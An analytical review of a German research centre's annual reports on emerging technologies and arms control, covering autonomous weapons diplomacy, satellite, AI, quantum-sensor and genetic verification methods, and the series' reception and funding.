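The edition's biotechnology topics include DNA synthesis and mirror life. DNA synthesis means building genetic sequences from scratch with chemicals or enzymes (CFG, *Emerging biotech atlas part two*). The 2024 Monitor had already recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA, and in June 2026 the peace report found that demands for EU-wide rules were still unmet. Mirror life would consist of organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. No one has created such an organism, but scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise one. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes a rare opportunity to prevent a global threat from emerging.

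The edition also includes an update on drones. According to the peace report, autonomy in drones so far mainly serves navigation, route planning and swarm coordination. Much of this technology comes from civilian robotics, such as delivery vehicles and warehouse machines, so export controls on weapons would not cover it. Another chapter compares different states' technology preferences, as the first edition did, and all four researchers who made the 2024 comparison are among the 2025 authors.

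### The near-term focus a year later

Diplomacy in 2026 mostly supported the editors' choice. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In June the Friedensgutachten called a legally binding ban unrealistic in 2026 and said that disputes over definitions and vetoes by leading technological powers were blocking all progress. AMC Insights (2026), from a disarmament centre at Uppsala University, suggested that willing states could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves, with a deadline and majority voting, as others had done in the Oslo process on cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but it could set a standard that more states come to follow.

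In November 2026, governments in Geneva decided to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Outside the UN talks, 61 states had already supported a Blueprint for Action on military AI in 2024, according to the peace report Friedensgutachten. The blueprint sets out requirements for human control and reliability but is not a ban. The Friedensgutachten takes the growing consensus as a sign that shared guardrails are possible. Negotiators now need to know what existing systems do and how people supervise them, and the 2025 edition addresses that kind of question. The rules may still leave out decision-support systems, even though armies already use them to choose targets.

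There are other good reasons to concentrate on the present. Researchers can examine deployed systems, and foreign ministries can act on advice about them. Erskine and Miller (2026) also focused on existing technologies in a special journal issue on AI and decisions to go to war. A dispute between the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the AI company Anthropic also showed how urgent today's questions are. According to the peace report, the dispute showed that ethical objections have limited effect against power politics.

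The growth in AI capabilities is the best argument against the Monitor's choice to cover only technology in use or close to it, because a yearly report with that scope will sometimes miss a capability until after it has arrived. The Friedensgutachten reports that AI makes cyberattacks considerably easier, because attackers can use it to develop malicious software and carry out complex attacks without deep expertise. Descriptions of AI can also age quickly, and the account of AI agents in the Monitor's first edition was out of date within two years.

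Schmid and colleagues note that government texts on AI risk already discuss the loss of human control, along with bias and lost jobs. Arms control works best before armies have come to rely on a weapon, and the peace report calls for it to become more preventive.

The editors' choice was right for most of the edition, since its readers need advice they can use now, but it was too strict as a rule for the whole theme. CNTR did not apply it to biology, where it included mirror life, a danger that does not yet exist and that governments may therefore be able to prevent. A similar chapter on more capable AI could have discussed which warning signs should prompt governments to act, without predicting whether or when a catastrophe would happen.

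## The 2026 edition on verification, and the reception of the series

In the first edition's editorial, CNTR promised to identify research that benefits security, and gave monitoring compliance with arms control agreements as its example. The third edition, *Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, makes such monitoring its focus theme.

### Verification with and without treaties

New START had expired nine months before the 2026 edition appeared. Russian President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its central limits for another year, but President Trump declined and sought talks that would also include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On-site inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty in 2023.

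VCDNP's *Prospects for Nuclear Verification in Times of Uncertainty and Crises*, an account of an expert workshop, describes treaty-based nuclear verification as in decline. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), published three weeks after the Monitor, calls arms control as a whole comatose at best, except for the international bodies that deal with chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards. It blames politics more than technology, especially American lack of interest after 2001, Russian treaty violations in the 2010s and the invasion of Ukraine.

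If the causes are mainly political, better sensors will not bring the treaties back. CNTR studies verification anyway because, in its view, governments still need shared knowledge about activities that could destabilise peace. The edition therefore looks for opportunities "with and without treaties", and CNTR requires the resulting knowledge to be reliable and internationally accessible.

The condition of access excludes much of what governments know. According to the German government's arms control report to parliament, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026), the German and Dutch intelligence services announced in July 2025 that Russia had repeatedly used the banned choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. A government that distrusts Germany can't check such a finding without the evidence, which intelligence services rarely share.

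The monitoring network for nuclear tests comes closer to what CNTR wants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but the network operates and shares its data with the states that signed the treaty. Five of its stations are in Germany. According to the German government, the network allows independent checks on whether states are keeping to their voluntary moratoriums on testing.

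UNIDIR had published a paper on the same problem a year earlier, *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig 2025). It describes "demonstrative verification", in which a state shows others that it is behaving as it claims. This could help a government that wants to reassure its rivals, but it is little use against one with something to hide.

Without a treaty, there is also no agreed definition of a violation, and no instrument can supply one. A satellite may show forty new missile launchers, but they break no rule if no limit exists. Verification without treaties can warn or reassure governments, but it can't establish that someone has cheated.

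### Commercial satellite imagery

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they cannot image the ground at night or through thick cloud. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and combine the echoes they receive along their path, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. The resulting images are detailed even in darkness or through cloud, but take more training to read than optical ones.

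PRIF thinks the large number of satellites and the public availability of their images have greatly changed what outsiders can know. Inspectors already rely on these images. In *Debrief*, an article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, Wall calls them a cornerstone of nuclear monitoring and reports that inspectors want better systems.

*Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sets out what satellites could do after New START. They can observe silos, bombers at air bases, submarines in port and mobile launchers at their bases. FAS considers large-scale silo construction nearly impossible to hide, and there is good evidence for this. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in China. But public evidence does not oblige a state to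 admit anything, and the German government notes that China still denies expanding its nuclear weapons programme.

FAS also wants the observed state to help. The state could open its silo doors when a satellite passes, to show whether there is a missile inside, and put unique markings on its bombers and mobile launchers. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter its bases, but the state would have to agree to these measures.

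Warheads are harder to monitor by satellite than launchers. One missile can carry several warheads, and under New START inspectors could look at the front section of a selected missile to count them. A satellite above an open silo can't count them, and it can't see spare warheads in a bunker. Satellites could therefore replace inspectors fairly well for a limit on launchers, but badly for a limit on warheads, which a new treaty might need to cover stored weapons.

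PRIF warns that the growing number of satellites also creates new vulnerabilities and verification problems. According to the German government, Russia and China are rapidly expanding their ability to wage war in space and can jam, blind, manipulate or destroy satellites. Germany has itself experienced interference. Users can also lose access without an attack, as happened in March 2025 when the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that it supplied through a government programme. A verification system that buys its images from companies in one country depends on that country's willingness to keep supplying them.

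Satellites are also difficult for arms control because they pose the dual-use problem raised in the first edition. A satellite that can approach and repair another could also disable it, and its design may not show which its owner intends.

### AI for selecting and evaluating data

Analysts cannot examine every satellite image, so they need a way to choose among them. PRIF expects AI to simplify selecting and evaluating data, provided that developers make the systems trustworthy. The 2025 edition had already argued in general terms for using AI in verification.

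Selection is the riskier of the two tasks. An analyst who examines an image that the software has misjudged may notice the mistake, but nobody examines an image that the software has discarded, so nobody would know that a violation was missed. Reinhold's point in the 2024 edition about officers who see only what a system has filtered for them also applies to inspectors.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the discarded images, but this would catch only frequent mistakes. If the software had discarded 100,000 images and ten of them showed something important, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Inspectors would therefore also have to add test images of known or staged violations and see how many the software finds.

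It is also unclear how much an inspected state should know about the software. An accused state will want an explanation, but a state with full access could try out camouflage on its own copy until it found a pattern that the software missed. As a compromise, all sides could agree on the training data and the tests, while the inspectorate keeps the finished system to itself. The inspected states would then have to trust the inspectorate, which some of them already do not.

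### Quantum sensors

Quantum sensors use atoms or electrons as measuring instruments. Atoms of the same isotope are identical, so they respond to gravity or a magnetic field in the same predictable way. In one type of gravity sensor, laser pulses split a falling cloud of very cold atoms into two paths and then recombine them. The paths end up out of step by an amount that depends on local gravity:

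φ = kgT²

Here φ is the phase difference between the paths, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the time between pulses, and k depends on the laser light. Doubling T quadruples the signal, so engineers want the atoms to fall for as long as possible.

An empty space underground slightly weakens gravity above it. A sensitive instrument could therefore help an inspector find an undeclared tunnel or chamber without digging. In 2022 a team from the University of Birmingham used this method outdoors to find a tunnel, but it was only about a metre below the surface. The signal weakens quickly with depth, so a deep military facility would be much harder to find. Other quantum sensors measure magnetic fields and could in principle help to detect metal inside a closed container.

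PRIF expects quantum sensors to allow measurements during inspections that used to be difficult or much more expensive. However, more precise measurements of nuclear warheads are not always better, because states keep the designs secret and won't let an inspector record details that could reveal them. Researchers have therefore developed devices with an "information barrier", which hides the measurement and displays only a result such as yes or no. The host has to believe that the device stores nothing else, and the inspector has to believe that the host has not tampered with it. Complicated new hardware makes both harder to confirm.

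PRIF requires all four technologies to be reliable, trustworthy and suitable for inspections. A quantum sensor could be reliable in a laboratory but neither trustworthy nor suitable for inspections at a missile base.

Other experts discussed the same sensors that month, when SIPRI (2026) brought together more than 20 experts and officials on 24 and 25 November to consider quantum technologies in nuclear verification. They discussed possible disarmament scenarios, what inspectors would need in each, and where quantum technologies might apply. This is a good approach because researchers who start with a promising device can easily overestimate the demand for it. SIPRI's account of the meeting does not assess the sensors, so it is evidence only of interest, not approval.

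The sensors also have military uses. For example, their precise measurements of gravity and motion could help submarines navigate without satellite signals. Göttsche wants governments to recognise the potential of new verification technologies early, invest in them and assess their dual-use risks. Research on these sensors may serve both inspectors and navies, so it will be difficult to fund only one use.

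### Tracing engineered organisms

Genetic attribution relies on software that matches an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. The software can be trained on public collections of plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories modify and exchange, because each entry names the laboratory that supplied it. It then ranks those laboratories by how likely each is to have made an unknown sequence.

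PRIF thinks such methods could help to establish where a biological threat came from. Reis had warned in the first edition that an attacker could imitate another laboratory's habits. The software could also go wrong without such deception, because a secret weapons laboratory is unlikely to have put its designs in a public collection. Unless the software can also answer "none of these", it will name the most similar laboratory in the collection, which may be innocent. High accuracy in a test where the right answer is always on the list is little evidence of how the software would perform in such a case.

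Even a correct match identifies at most who designed the organism. Someone else may have stolen a sample or copied a published sequence. Investigators would still need conventional evidence, such as medical records, witnesses and samples with a documented history.

The results could at least be used in an existing international procedure, which allows the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of biological weapons when a member state asks. CNTR's Una Jakob has co-written papers on strengthening this mechanism and on how ready it is. Because the mechanism deals with alleged use, attribution would usually help after an attack rather than uncover a secret programme beforehand.

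### What Germany should do

PRIF recommends that Germany support the development and introduction of new verification technologies in negotiations. It also calls for targeted research funding to help methods move from basic research into use, and for creative approaches such as using information from civil society.

The funding advice is the most practical. A prototype that works in a university laboratory still has to withstand transport and bad weather, and suspicious hosts have to accept it. Companies have little reason to pay for field tests when their only customers would be a few inspectorates. Joint trials with states that might host an inspection would be a good use of public money, because those states could raise their objections early.

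Some less ambitious technology might help sooner. In *Arms control and EDT*, a chapter of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Schörnig says the most obvious case is uncrewed systems that take measurements or samples in places too dangerous for people. Nuclear inspectors already face such conditions, and participants at the VCDNP workshop discussed how hard it is to apply safeguards in war zones and disaster areas. A laboratory can analyse a sample collected by a robot as it would any other, so nobody has to accept a new kind of evidence.

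The discovery of the silos near Yumen shows why CNTR takes civil society seriously. Private researchers can publish their images and coordinates for anyone to check, which meets CNTR's condition of international access better than an intelligence agency's findings do. But they have no right to enter a site and no duty to cover every country equally, and what they study depends on donors and on which images they can afford. They are therefore more useful for raising questions than for confirming that a state has nothing to hide.

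### Who has used the Monitor

Most of the visible attention to the Monitor comes from the people who make it, and their publicity does not show whether the report reached its intended readers. PRIF issued a press release for each edition and offered advance copies of the second. PEASEC, whose head is a CNTR author, advertised the 2025 edition on its website. CNTR gave the starting time of the third edition's online launch in both German and US Eastern time, evidently hoping for an audience abroad.

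CNTR's researchers also reuse the Monitor in their other work. The PRIF Blog article links to the 2025 chapter on "warfare at machine speed" to support its point about faster military decisions. The 2026 Friedensgutachten, a peace report that PRIF co-publishes, cites the chapter on AI in monitoring and verification. Because of PRIF's role and the many authors the two publications share, this citation is not independent recognition. It may still be the Monitor's most effective route to politicians, as the peace report is better known and much broader in scope.

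The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a European network of research institutes, includes the 2025 edition in a reading list beside papers by researchers such as VCDNP's Noah Mayhew. Another of its lists includes the same edition with Suckau's paper on additive manufacturing and two of Jakob's papers on biological investigations. These lists help readers find the Monitor, but a listing doesn't mean that anyone has assessed its quality. The Consortium also has ties to the Monitor, since PRIF has long been one of the institutes that run the Consortium and Schörnig wrote its course unit on new technologies.

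The panel at the 2025 German Forum on Security Policy in Berlin brought the Monitor's subject to an audience beyond peace research. But drones and AI were prominent in security policy that year regardless of the Monitor, so the choice of topic is weak evidence that the book had an effect.

No independent review of any edition has been found. This means little for the third edition, which is only a month old, but more for the first, which has been free to read since November 2024. Part of the reason may be that the field is small, and many of the people best qualified to review the Monitor probably work with its authors. For example, VeSPoTec's *New Special Collection on Nuclear Verification in ZeFKo* announces a set of journal articles on AI, remote sensing and other aspects of verification, which Göttsche edited with colleagues from King's College London and RWTH Aachen University.

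### The ministry as funder and reader

Influence on policy is harder to establish than readership, because CNTR and the German government already agree on much. In its May 2026 arms control report, the government names verification as an example of the opportunities AI offers, six months after the Monitor made a similar case. But the government "reaffirms" the need to use such opportunities, which suggests that it already held this view.

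A clearer example is the 2026 peace report's call for Germany to support the proposed scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the German government, the body goes back to a German proposal from 2019, four years before CNTR existed, so the researchers were encouraging the government to continue its own policy.

The Foreign Office, which sent the arms control report to parliament, also funds CNTR. In the first editorial, the editors thank it for its "generous support". The ministry is among the readers best placed to act on the Monitor's advice. The arrangement has advantages, since officials are more likely to read work they have paid for, and researchers who know the ministry can give advice that fits a real negotiation.

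It also gives the researchers a reason to avoid awkward subjects. Authors who hope for further funding can judge for themselves what would be unwelcome, even if the ministry censors nothing. The editorial doesn't mention whether the ministry suggests themes or sees drafts, which readers would need to know to judge how independent the Monitor is.

CNTR has a more direct interest in the recommendation on research funding. It is asking the state to spend more on putting verification research into practice, a field in which its own members work, and its current funding ends in 2027. The advice may well be right, since the German Council of Science and Humanities also called for more technical peace research and was not asking for money for itself. The permanent posts the Council wanted would also make researchers less dependent on one ministry's goodwill.

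Government funding is normal in this field. The German Foreign Office also supports the SIPRI project behind the quantum roundtable, so both institutes' interest in quantum sensors may partly reflect their shared funder's priorities. Their work on the subject is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if they had separate funders.

There is no sign that public funding has silenced PRIF. The PRIF Blog article remarks that even Germany, the "civilian power", is spending large sums on new weapons and on older systems once considered obsolete. The Monitor's own advice has been easier for the Foreign Office to accept, because it mostly recommends that Germany support standards, talks and research, and the government already describes arms control as a complement to deterrence and defence. A chapter on the risks of Germany's own military AI or drone purchases would test the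 Monitor's independence better, since its advice might conflict with decisions the government has already made.
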